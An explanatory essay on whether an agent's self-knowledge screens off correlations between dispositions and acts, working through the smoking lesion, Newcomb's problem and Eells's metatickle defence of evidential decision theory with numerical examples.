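# Whether an agent's self-knowledge screens off correlations between its dispositions and its acts

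## Dispositions, acts and what it means to screen off a correlation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether the evidence an act gives about her should influence her choice. For example, someone who checks the front door four times before bed gives everyone, including herself, some reason to think she has an anxious temperament. If anxious people also tend to have high blood pressure, the checking is also a reason to expect high blood pressure, even though checking doesn't cause it. A prior question is whether the act still gives her any evidence if she already knows what she is like.

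An *act* here is the option an agent takes, treated as something that can have a probability and can be evidence. This differs from the decision theory that most economists use, in which the agent assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to her own acts (Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). A *disposition* is a standing feature of an agent that makes some acts more likely than others, such as a temperament or a gene that produces a craving.

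A disposition causes acts, so an act can be evidence of the disposition and of whatever else the disposition causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next one will too, although the first toss has no influence on the second. Suppose, for illustration, that the coin lands heads either nine times in ten or one time in ten, and that the two biases are equally likely. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. After one head, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 0.82, because the first head is evidence that the coin favours heads. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second toss from the first.

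### Conditional probability, common causes and screening off

The probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of the act:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

The definition works only if P(A) is above zero, so it provides no probabilities conditional on an act that the agent is certain she will not perform. S and A are correlated when P(S | A) differs from P(S), that is, when learning A would change one's estimate of S.

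The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in *The Direction of Time* (1956) that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, a *common cause* explains the correlation. A common cause is an earlier factor that influences both events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives his example of a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights. They eat together, and the food is sometimes tainted. Suppose it is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not. Each is then ill on 17 percent of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9 percent of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3 percent. So a stage manager who hears that the leading lady is ill should raise her probability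 that the leading man is ill from 0.17 to about 0.43.

Now suppose the manager already knows that the food was tainted. Her probability that the leading man is ill is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 whatever she hears about the leading lady. If she knows that the food was fine, it is 0.1 and stays there. Reichenbach's term for this is *screening off*. A fact T screens off S from A when

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

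Once we know T, learning A no longer changes the probability of S. Reichenbach required the same equality to hold when the common cause is absent, so the manager's second case matters as much as her first.

The formula does not require T to be the common cause itself. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives an example from the 2008 American presidential election. Learning that a voter comes from Massachusetts rather than Alabama is good evidence that she voted for Barack Obama. But in the polls Weatherson cites, voters who supported abortion rights backed Obama at roughly the same rate in both states, a little under two to one. Once we know that the voter supports abortion rights, her home state is no further help in predicting her vote, even though her opinion did not cause her to live where she does. This matters for dispositions because an agent may have no access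 to the gene or brain structure behind her behaviour, yet know of something on the causal path from it to her act, such as a craving.

Partial knowledge, however, can fail to screen off a correlation. If two events have two separate common causes, a person who knows about only one of the causes should still expect the events to go together because of the other. If a common cause comes in degrees, knowing its exact value may screen off the correlation between its effects, while knowing only that the value is "high" leaves some of the correlation in place.

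### Two theories of choice

*Evidential decision theory*, whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on the act. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, and u(A and S) is how good it would be to perform A in state S, then the evidential value of A is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A and S₂) + …

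*Causal decision theory* tells her to choose the act that she expects to bring about the best results, ignoring what the act merely indicates. There are several formulations. In a simple one, the states have to be matters that the act does not influence, and the agent uses their plain probabilities:

U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A and S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A and S₂) + …

Even with this restriction, states can include facts about how outcomes depend on acts. David Lewis, one of the theory's founders, took each state to be a full hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Such a hypothesis can include "I will pass the exam only if I study", and studying does not make that statement true or false.

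Evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice in most decisions. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describe a student who is 90 percent confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20 percent confident if she does not. Studying means missing out on fun. She values a pass without fun at 1, a pass with fun at 5, a fail without fun at −8 and a fail with fun at −2. Evidential theory advises her to study, because the expected value of studying is 0.1 and that of not studying is −0.6. Causal theory yields the same figures as long as the whole difference between 90 and 20 percent reflects the effect of studying on her chances.

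The theories disagree when an act is correlated with a state that it does not affect. Lewis (1988, first published 1981) objected in *Causal decision theory* that evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" in such cases. One advantage of evidential theory is that its formula does not involve causes. Philosophers have never agreed on what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word from philosophy, whereas conditional probability is comparatively well understood.

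### The smoking lesion

The standard example of a harmful-looking but harmless act is smoking, in an imagined case where smoking and lung cancer share a common cause. The statistician Ronald Fisher raised this possibility about actual smoking in the 1950s, after researchers had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers. He objected that the figures did not establish cause. In *Cancer and Smoking*, a letter of 1957, he offered as one alternative that smoking and cancer "are both influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype". He returned to the idea in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*. Fisher was wrong, because smoking does cause lung cancer. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) reports P. D. Stolley's 1991 judgement that Fisher never produced data or organised a study to follow up his hypothesis.

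Philosophers kept the hypothesis as a piece of fiction. In the version used here, an inherited lesion causes cancer and also causes an urge to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. The numbers are an illustration and come from no medical study:

- Half of all people have the lesion.
- The urge has probability 0.9 in a person with the lesion and 0.1 in a person without it.
- A person with the urge smokes with probability 0.9, a person without it with probability 0.1.
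- Cancer has probability 0.8 with the lesion and 0.1 without, whether or not the person smokes.
- Smoking is worth 10 to the agent, and cancer costs her 100.

The first step is to find how strongly smoking indicates the lesion. A person with the lesion can come to smoke with the urge (0.9 × 0.9) or without it (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 0.82 in all. For a person without the lesion the same sum gives 0.18. Since half of all people have the lesion, half of all people smoke, and the probability of the lesion is 0.82 given smoking and 0.18 given abstaining. The probabilities of cancer follow:

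P(cancer | smoke) = 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.674

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.226

An evidential agent puts these into her formula. Smoking has the value 10 − 67.4 = −57.4 and abstaining has the value −22.6, so she abstains. A causal agent uses the unconditional probability of cancer, 0.45, for both options. Smoking then has the value 10 − 45 = −35 and abstaining −45, so she smokes. She could have reached that verdict without knowing how common the lesion is, because smoking is better by 10 whether she has the lesion (−70 against −80) or not (0 against −10).

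According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, almost everyone agrees with the causal agent that "do not smoke" is the wrong advice in this story. The agent who abstains gives up something she enjoys without changing her risk of cancer, which is 0.8 if she has the lesion and 0.1 if she does not. Tobacco companies promoted the common-cause story in the hope that people who believed it would go on smoking, but an evidential agent who believed it would quit, just as she would if she thought that cigarettes caused the disease.

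Still, her arithmetic is correct. In a population like the one described, 67.4 percent of smokers and 22.6 percent of abstainers would get cancer, and someone who knew nothing about a person except whether she smoked would be right to use those figures. The lesion screens off cancer from smoking, but the agent does not know whether she has the lesion. The evidential verdict depends on the gap of 0.448 between the two probabilities. Since cancer lowers her utility by 100 and smoking raises it by 10, she abstains whenever the gap is above 0.1, and she would smoke if something she knew brought it below 0.1.

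### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the other standard case, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and knows that he is usually right.

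| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose, as Huttegger does, that the predictor is 90 percent reliable. The probability that the million is there is then 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both. With value measured in dollars, the evidential count is:

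V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

An evidential agent takes one box, and with these payoffs she would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05 percent reliable. A causal agent takes both. She reasons that the million is either there or not, and that nothing she does now will change that. Whatever probability she gives to its being there, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

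Philosophers are far more evenly divided here than over the lesion, and have reached no consensus in more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that those who left with a thousand never had a chance of getting a million. They also ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants her to do well. The friend would advise her to take both boxes whether the opaque one was full or empty.

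The friend's advice leads to a peculiar result that *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* sets as an exercise. An evidential agent would pay the predictor $500 *not* to tell her what the opaque box contains. If she knew the contents, she would take both boxes, because her act would no longer be evidence about what they are. This is the extreme case of screening off, in which the agent knows the state itself. But before she knows, she sees taking both boxes as a sign that the opaque one is empty, so she would rather not find out.

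Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem if one assumes, as seems reasonable, that the predictor detected a disposition in the agent that led both to his forecast and to her choice. The disposition then corresponds to the lesion, and the contents of the box correspond to the cancer. The story leaves out how the disposition produces the choice. The lesion leads to smoking through an urge, which a person could presumably notice in herself, but Newcomb's agent has no such hint about what the predictor saw.

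Neither calculation used what the agent knows about herself. The figure of 0.674 is the cancer rate among all smokers, with or without the urge, and the predictor's 90 percent likewise covers people of every sort. An agent who is deciding knows more than this. She may feel the urge or notice that she does not, and she has at least some idea of what she believes and wants. Some defenders of evidential theory argue that this self-knowledge screens off the misleading correlations, so that evidential and causal theory agree after all. This argument is known as the "tickle defence". What happens to the 0.674 and the 0.226, and to the 900,000 and the 101,000, when the agent knows her own states?

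## How a noticed urge removes the correlation, and how accurate the noticing must be

*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* presents the tickle defence as follows. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and people can usually tell whether they have an urge. Before deciding whether to smoke, the agent infers that she probably has the lesion if she feels the urge, and that she probably doesn't if she doesn't feel it. Smoking then gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so it is no longer bad news, and evidential theory recommends smoking.

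We can check the argument with the numbers from the previous section. Among 10,000 people the expected figures are:

| | People | Cancer cases | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smoke | 4,500 | 3,285 | 0.73 |
| Urge, abstain | 500 | 365 | 0.73 |
| No urge, smoke | 500 | 85 | 0.17 |
| No urge, abstain | 4,500 | 765 | 0.17 |

The 5,000 smokers have 3,370 cases of cancer and the 5,000 abstainers have 1,130, which gives the rates of 0.674 and 0.226 calculated earlier. The gap of 0.448 exists only because nine in ten smokers have the urge, compared with one in ten abstainers. Among people who have the urge, smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people who lack it.

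An agent who feels the urge therefore uses 0.73 as the probability of cancer in both lines of the evidential formula. Smoking has the value 10 − 73 = −63 and abstaining −73. If she notices that she has no urge, the values are −7 and −17. She smokes in both cases, by the same margin of 10 that the causal agent found. Feeling the urge is still bad news, since it raises her probability of cancer from 0.45 to 0.73, but she can't avoid that news by abstaining.

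A causal diagram shows why this works. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

```
cancer  ←  lesion  →  urge  →  smoking
```

Smoking is evidence of cancer only because it is evidence of the urge, which is evidence of the lesion. Once the agent knows it has the urge, smoking gives it no further evidence of cancer. The lesion affects smoking only through the urge, so P(smoke | lesion and urge) = P(smoke | urge) = 0.9. It follows that P(lesion | smoke and urge) = P(lesion | urge), which is also 0.9.

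The urge removes the correlation between the lesion and smoking even though one person in ten who has the urge has no lesion. A blood test that detects the lesion with the same 90 percent reliability, and is connected with smoking only through the lesion, leaves some of the correlation in place. After a positive test, the probability of cancer is 0.78 if she smokes and 0.56 if she abstains, and the remaining gap of 0.22 is more than enough to make her abstain. The urge screens off the act from the lesion completely because it lies on the only path from the lesion to the act, and the blood test does not.

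Huttegger defines a tickle as a "reliable signal of underlying states". In one example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is in the box, so she knows as much as a friend who has looked inside. A smoker learns far less from noticing her urge, and in ordinary cases something like that urge is the most an agent could hope to notice.

### When introspection can err

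So far we have assumed that the agent is infallible about her urge. Suppose now that she has only a *reading* of it, meaning any report or measurement of an internal state, whether by introspection or by an outside instrument. The reading is correct with probability r, whether or not the urge is present. Suppose also that the reading is independent of her act, conditional on whether the urge is present.

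Take an agent whose reading says that she has the urge. Half of all people have it, so before she considers her act, her probability of having it is r. The act then shifts that probability, because people with the urge usually smoke and people without it usually don't:

P(urge | reading and smoke) = 0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1(1 − r))

P(urge | reading and abstain) = 0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9(1 − r))

The urge raises the probability of cancer from 0.17 to 0.73, a difference of 0.56. The gap in cancer probability between smokers and abstainers is therefore 0.56 times the difference between the fraction of smokers who have the urge and the fraction of abstainers who have it.

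| r | Cancer if she smokes | Cancer if she abstains | Gap | Evidential advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.674 | 0.226 | 0.448 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 0.723 | 0.450 | 0.273 | Abstain |
| 0.95 | 0.727 | 0.550 | 0.177 | Abstain |
| 0.98 | 0.729 | 0.643 | 0.086 | Smoke |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0 | Smoke |

A reading with r = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so the original gap returns. At each r, the gap is the same whether the reading is "urge" or "no urge", because the numbers in the story are symmetrical.

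A reading that is right nine times in ten still leaves much of the correlation in place, because abstaining is evidence that the reading was wrong. Of 5,000 people whose reading indicates an urge, 4,500 have one and 500 don't. A tenth of those with the urge abstain, and so do nine tenths of those without it, which is 450 people from each group. So an agent who reads an urge in herself and then abstains has an even chance of having misread herself. An evidential agent would prefer to learn that she lacks the urge, so this gives her a reason to abstain.

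The advice changes when the gap falls below 0.1, which happens at an r of about 0.976. That is a high standard for a report on one's own motives. Two less accurate readings can meet it together. If each is right 90 percent of the time and both indicate an urge, they are equivalent to a single reading with an r of 0.988. But this requires their errors to be independent, and someone who consults her feelings twice is likely to make the same mistake both times.

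The r in these formulas is the agent's own estimate of her accuracy. An evidential agent who believes she never misreads herself will smoke, even if her introspection is no better than chance.

### Accuracy and stakes

The threshold of 0.1 is the value of smoking divided by the disutility of cancer, 10 / 100, so the accuracy she needs depends on both values. If the disutility of cancer were only 30, she would need an r of about 0.85 to smoke. If it were 1,000, she would need about 0.998. If it were below about 22, she would smoke without knowing anything about her urge, since the value of smoking would exceed the expected loss from even the full gap of 0.448.

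Newcomb's problem requires far more accurate self-knowledge, because the sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. Suppose that half of all agents are disposed to take one box, that agents act on their disposition nine times in ten, and that the predictor detects the disposition without error. He is right about the choice 90 percent of the time, as before. An evidential agent who knows her disposition for certain takes both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more whichever disposition she has. If she can misread her disposition, she takes both only if she does so less than about once in 9,000 times. The tickle defence can therefore succeed for the smoker but fail for the Newcomb agent, even if both know themselves equally well.

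The required accuracy also rises as the correlation between urge and act gets stronger. Suppose the utilities are the original ones, but 99 percent of people with the urge smoke and only 1 percent of people without it do. Abstaining despite an urge is then so rare that a person who seems to have done it has quite possibly misread herself, so r must reach about 0.998 for the advice to change.

### A second route from the lesion to the act

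So far we have assumed that the lesion affects smoking only through the urge. Suppose it also makes people more likely to smoke without their feeling it, perhaps by weakening their self-control. We then add an arrow to the diagram directly from the lesion to smoking. Suppose that among people with the urge, 95 percent of those with the lesion smoke and 45 percent of those without it do. Among people without the urge, 55 percent of those with the lesion smoke and 5 percent of those without it do. Overall, 90 percent of people with the urge still smoke, as do 10 percent of people without the urge.

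When the agent's reading is perfect and shows the urge, her probability of cancer is 0.765 if she smokes and 0.415 if she abstains. The gap is 0.35, so she abstains. When the reading shows no urge, the probabilities are 0.485 and 0.135, and the gap is the same. Without any self-knowledge the gap would be 0.574, so knowing whether she has the urge removes some of the correlation, but better introspection of the urge can't remove the rest.

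A weak second route has less effect. If the lesion shifts the chance of smoking by 10 percentage points among people who feel alike, and the overall smoking rates stay the same, the gap is 0.07 and she smokes. The break-even point is a shift of about 14 points.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes a case with an unfelt influence of this kind. Someone in a cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. He is very suggestible, and is nearly sure that he will go to the lobby only if the signal moves him. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so evidential theory recommends it, although he is nearly certain that the trip is useless. Noticing his desire doesn't remove the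 correlation, because he wants popcorn whether or not the signal is there.

An influence can also act after the agent has chosen. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) discusses Bas van Fraassen's case of two prisoners who think alike and must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each believes that he might slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and that the other prisoner tends to slip in the same way. The slips don't come from his beliefs and desires, so knowing those doesn't remove the correlation between the two acts.

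Van Fraassen also suggested a version of the smoking case in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that the agent is then really choosing between *trying* to smoke and not smoking. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so evidential theory tells her to try, and *Realistic Newcomb Problems* accepts this answer. The answer helps much less in the case of the man in the cinema, because the signal changes his mind, so his trying to reach the lobby is as good a sign of popcorn as his getting there.

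### Four conditions on a reading

These cases suggest that a reading screens off an act only if it covers every route from the common cause to the act, is accurate, arrives before the choice, and leaves each act possible.

Coverage depends on the routes the agent believes in, because evidential theory uses her probabilities. She need not be sure that there is only one route. If she gives a probability of 0.2 to the version in which the lesion has a second route, and 0.8 to the original version, a perfect reading of her urge leaves a gap of 0.07, and she smokes. She abstains once the probability of the second route exceeds about 0.29. Some defenders of evidential theory argue that in a rational agent every route runs through her beliefs and desires. If so, knowing her beliefs and desires would give her full coverage.

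Accurate noticing includes getting the strength of a state right. A commenter on *The Smoking Lesion*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, describes a world in which the lesion causes a desire strong enough that everyone who has it smokes. A person there might feel some desire but be unable to tell by introspection whether it was that strong, and would find out only by whether she smoked. Her report that she has a desire would be true, but it would not screen off the act from the lesion, because people with and without the lesion could truthfully make it.

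The commenter's example also shows why the agent has to know her desire before she chooses. If she learns of it only by watching what she does, her act is her evidence for the desire, so when she chooses she doesn't yet have the knowledge that would screen off the act. Ahmed suggests that she could learn of the desire while deliberating, as she becomes confident that she will smoke. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* objects that this comes too late. While she is only fairly confident, the supposition that she smokes is still bad news, and by the time she is certain, she has made up her mind.

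The reading must leave each act possible. If she is certain that she will smoke, the probability of cancer given that she abstains is undefined, so evidential theory has no value for abstaining to compare with the value of smoking. Suppose that everyone with the urge smokes and nobody else does. Then no level of accuracy makes her reading of the urge work. If the reading has any chance of error, abstaining would prove that it was wrong, and the gap is the full 0.56. If the reading cannot err, she is certain that she will smoke, and the gap is undefined.

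Some commenters on Less Wrong concluded that a person in such a world has no decision to make, because smoking would be irresistible for people with the lesion and unthinkable for everyone else. Others replied that she might still deliberate for days, and that if determinism is true, the state of her brain settles every decision she makes. The reply seems right for evidential theory, which requires her to give each act a probability above zero. She can do that even if something in her brain has already settled what she will do, as long as she doesn't know what it is.

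A very small probability of taking an action can also distort the action's calculated value. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. The agent can calculate a value for the best action, but that value assumes the cosmic rays hit, so the agent may wrongly rank the inferior action higher. Similarly, if nearly everyone with the urge smokes, the few who abstain may be unusual, perhaps already too ill to smoke. Abstaining would then be evidence of illness, even for someone who knew her urge perfectly.

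### Knowing the colour of one's eyes

Ordinary self-knowledge meets all four conditions in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but there is no prediction. A highly reliable observer looked at the agent yesterday, and the opaque box contains the million if the observer judged that she has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and other people tend to take both. Someone who hears only that a stranger took one box should then expect the stranger to have blue eyes and be a million dollars richer.

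The agent knows what colour her eyes are. If the observer is right 90 percent of the time and her eyes are blue, the probability that the million is there is 0.9 whatever she does. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 to her, and taking both is worth $901,000. If her eyes are green, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. In either case, taking both boxes is the better choice under evidential theory, as Wells points out, and also under causal theory.

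The observer's judgement depended on the colour of her eyes, so her choice could be evidence about the box only by being evidence of that colour. She has known the colour since childhood, with far less chance of error than one in 9,000. Knowing it does not settle what she will do, since blue-eyed people sometimes take both boxes.

Wells compares this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses a brain scan. The predictor forecasts that the agent will take one box if and only if the scan indicates that she has a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. The property plays the same part as the blue eyes, and an agent who knew her scan result for certain would take both boxes on either theory. But she can't see the property in a mirror, and she can learn about it by introspection only through its effects on what she thinks and wants.

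## The argument that knowing one's beliefs and desires is enough

Ellery Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), argued that the agent doesn't need to observe the neural property. If she is rational, it can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she can know what those are. He had published an earlier version of the argument in 1981. Eells believed that taking both boxes is the right choice in Newcomb's problem, a view that had led several other philosophers to give up evidential theory. He kept the theory and argued that, properly applied, it gives the same advice as causal theory. He also thought that a theory that handled these cases without mentioning causes would have important advantages over one that relied on causes.

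An agent in Newcomb's problem may feel no urge that indicates what the predictor saw, but anyone who deliberates has beliefs and desires. Eells therefore replaced the felt urge with a *metatickle*, a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. The beliefs are her probabilities and the desires are her utilities, so the metatickle contains the numbers used to calculate expected value.

### The premises

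The argument starts from three premises:

1. A common cause leads a rational agent to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act come out best when she weighs her options.
2. The agent believes this about herself.
3. By the time she chooses, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.

In the smoking case, the lesion might make cigarettes more attractive to an agent. If she is rational, she smokes because smoking is then the best option given her beliefs and desires, and the lesion affects her choice in no other way. So two rational people with exactly the same beliefs and desires should be equally likely to smoke, even if only one of them has the lesion.

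Eells needs the second premise because smoking is still bad news for an agent who suspects that the lesion also influences her in some hidden way, even if she is wrong.

### The derivation

Let T be the metatickle, C the common cause, A the act and S the state the agent cares about. In the smoking case, C is the lesion and S is cancer. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in formulas. If the common cause influences the act only through her beliefs and desires, then once these are fixed it makes no difference to the probability of the act:

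P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical. If the lesion gives no information about whether she will smoke, smoking gives no information about whether she has the lesion:

P(C | A and T) = P(C | T)

The conclusion Eells wants is that smoking gives no information about cancer either:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

This doesn't follow from the previous line alone. It also requires that the act be uninformative about the state once we know whether the common cause is present:

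P(S | A and C and T) = P(S | C and T)

The same must hold with not-C in place of C. To see how this extra premise completes the proof, split the probability of cancer into the case with the lesion and the case without it:

P(S | A and T) = P(C | A and T) × P(S | A and C and T) + P(not-C | A and T) × P(S | A and not-C and T)

The earlier result lets us delete A from the probabilities of C and not-C, and the extra premise lets us delete it from the probabilities of S. The right side then reduces to P(S | T).

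Without the extra premise, smoking can be evidence of cancer even when it is no evidence of the lesion. Suppose that nine in ten people with the urge have the lesion, and that the smoking rate among people with the urge is nine in ten both with and without the lesion. Smoking is harmless, but among those with the lesion the cancer rate is 0.85 for smokers and 0.35 for abstainers. Among those without it, the rate is 0.1 for everyone. The probability of cancer is then 0.775 for a smoker and 0.325 for an abstainer, so an evidential agent with the utilities used earlier would abstain.

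In this example, something besides the lesion must connect smoking with cancer. If it is a second common cause, Eells can reply that it too would have to work through a rational agent's beliefs and desires, so knowing them would also remove its influence. He can't give this reply if the factor interferes after the agent has chosen.

A common cause that satisfies the extra premise forms what Reichenbach called a "conjunctive fork" with its effects. Eells and Elliott Sober (1986), in *Common causes and decision theory*, acknowledged that Eells's book had assumed such a fork, and defended evidential theory without that assumption. They held that their remaining assumptions were about rational deliberation, not the nature of causality.

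### Why the argument recommends two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, the common cause is whatever feature of the agent's mind the predictor detected. By Eells's argument, this feature can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows these, her choice tells her nothing more about the feature, and so nothing more about the box. Let p be her probability that the million is there, given what she knows about herself. Then:

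V(one box) = 1,000,000 × p

V(two boxes) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

She takes both boxes whatever p is, because p now stands in both lines where the original calculation had 0.9 and 0.1.

An evidential agent who reasons like this gives up the million dollars that one-boxers usually get. If the predictor is good at forecasting people who follow Eells's argument, he will have left the opaque box empty, and she will get $1,000, like the causal agent. Eells accepted that outcome because he thought taking both boxes was correct.

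Huttegger points out that Eells's basic argument leaves open whether the metatickle describes the beliefs an agent starts with or those she acquires while deliberating. Richard Jeffrey, who offered a related defence, took it to describe the beliefs she has when deliberation ends. The choice matters because her earlier and later beliefs can favour different acts. If an evidential agent is inclined to take one box, it is because she believes that doing so is a sign of the million. According to Eells's argument, she loses this belief when she learns what she believes and wants, and her beliefs then favour taking two boxes.

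### Influence through the decision rule

To make a choice, an agent needs a decision rule as well as beliefs and desires, and a common cause might influence which rule she follows. Suppose two people agree about every probability in Newcomb's problem and value money equally, but one maximises evidential value and takes one box, while the other maximises causal value and takes both. If the predictor forecasts choices by detecting which rule people follow, knowing one's beliefs and desires does nothing to remove the correlation between prediction and choice.

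In a passage that Khan quotes, Eells ruled this out by assuming that a rational agent believes the common cause has too little influence to affect which act she finds correct in light of her beliefs and desires. Her rationality has its own causes, such as her training and genetic make-up, and she believes their influence "will be overwhelming". A gene for enjoying cigarettes might make her want to smoke, but she doesn't expect it to change how she weighs her desires.

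This is plausible for the gene but less so for Newcomb's predictor, who has good reason to find out which decision theory a person accepts. The training that made her rational may also have made her an evidential or causal decision theorist, so the predictor could have detected that training.

Eells could add the decision rule to the metatickle. Someone who knows that she follows evidential theory already knows what the predictor learned by detecting her rule. But an agent who knows her probabilities, her utilities and her rule can work out what she will do. If she becomes certain of it, evidential theory cannot assign a value to the other act. Self-knowledge that covers every route from the common cause to the act may therefore rule out some of the acts she is choosing between.

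### Slips between choice and act

The premises concern what the agent chooses, but she can slip and fail to do what she has chosen. In van Fraassen's case of the two prisoners, each believes that if he slips, the other probably slips in the same way. Suppose each serves four years if both inform and one year if both stay silent. If only one informs, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner knows that his beliefs and desires will lead him to choose to inform, and that the same is true of the other. Each slips and stays silent one time in a hundred, and when one slips, the other also slips nine times in ten.

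If the prisoner stays silent, he must have slipped, so the other prisoner has probably slipped too. His expected sentence is 1.9 years if he stays silent and almost four if he informs. Evidential theory therefore favours silence, although informing would shorten his sentence whatever the other does.

Armendt states a condition, "symmetric fallibility", that would rule out such cases. Given the agent's beliefs and desires and what the other prisoner does, the agent must be as likely to choose to inform but stay silent as to choose silence but inform. The two kinds of slip then cancel out, so the probability of each act equals the probability of choosing it. If the choice is uninformative about what the other prisoner does, the act is too.

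Eells and Sober defended a similar condition, that a rational agent regards the direction of her slips as random with respect to the outcome. In their view, an agent who believes that her act will match the outcome however she deliberates shouldn't think that decision theory applies to her problem. They conceded that causal decision theory might do better when something enforces the correlation only part of the time, but they thought decision theory didn't apply to such a problem to the extent that the correlation was enforced.

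Armendt answers that deliberation becomes pointless only in extreme cases. In the example above, the prisoner's choice determines his act 99 times in 100, so he has good reason to deliberate carefully. Armendt adds that evidential theory still fails in problems where decision theory applies only to some degree, so Eells and Sober's concession only partly protects evidential theory.

### Lewis's partly rational agent

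David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected, in a passage Huttegger quotes, that decision theory should also tell a *partly* rational agent what to do. Such an agent can face a Newcomb problem if something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choice, or if she cannot tell before she acts how strong those beliefs and desires are.

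The evidential smoker abstains when the lesion has a strong influence on smoking other than through her urge, and also when she can misread her urge. A causal agent smokes in both cases, because she doesn't have to know why she wants to smoke as long as she knows that smoking is harmless.

Huttegger replies that causal theory is also very demanding. It requires the agent to assign probabilities to hypotheses about how everything she cares about depends on what she does, and a less than ideally rational person may be unable to do this well. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the two theories to see which would be the better guide. Whether people can actually follow a theory is important, but he treats it as a separate question.

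That comparison is legitimate, and it shows that some failures of evidential theory are due to missing inputs. But it doesn't answer Lewis's question about what the partly rational agent should do. The smoker may know that cigarettes are harmless in her world and still be poor at judging her own cravings. With the knowledge she has, she would choose correctly by following causal theory but not by following evidential theory.

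Eells himself wrote, in a paper that Sobel quotes, that "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents". In his book, he separates gathering information from evaluating one's options with the information one has, and says that decision theory is mainly about the second. An ignorant person can therefore evaluate her options as rationally as an expert. If knowledge of one's own desires counts as information, a smoker who lacks it could be perfectly rational by this standard and still abstain. To avoid this result, Eells would have to treat self-knowledge, unlike other knowledge, as part of being rational.

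There is some case for assuming that an agent knows her own beliefs and desires, because she can't calculate expected values without using her probabilities and utilities. Huttegger applies a similar point that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker made about game theory. Stalnaker found it unclear how anyone could act on her beliefs without introspective access to them. He anticipated the objection that many beliefs are unconscious, and replied that "if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs". Someone can have access to a belief without being able to put it into words.

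Stalnaker's point makes the self-knowledge premise less demanding than it first appears, because the smoker needn't be able to report that cigarettes are worth 10 to her. But her knowledge of her desires, conscious or not, has to affect the probability of cancer she uses in her decision. Otherwise she will still use 0.674 and 0.226. Stalnaker's point also doesn't settle how accurately she knows the strength of her desires, which was half of Lewis's complaint.

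### Objections that don't depend on poor self-knowledge

Lewis was one of several early critics. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* in 1983, and Jackson added a postscript on the metatickle version when a collection reprinted it in 1985. Eells replied in the same volume.

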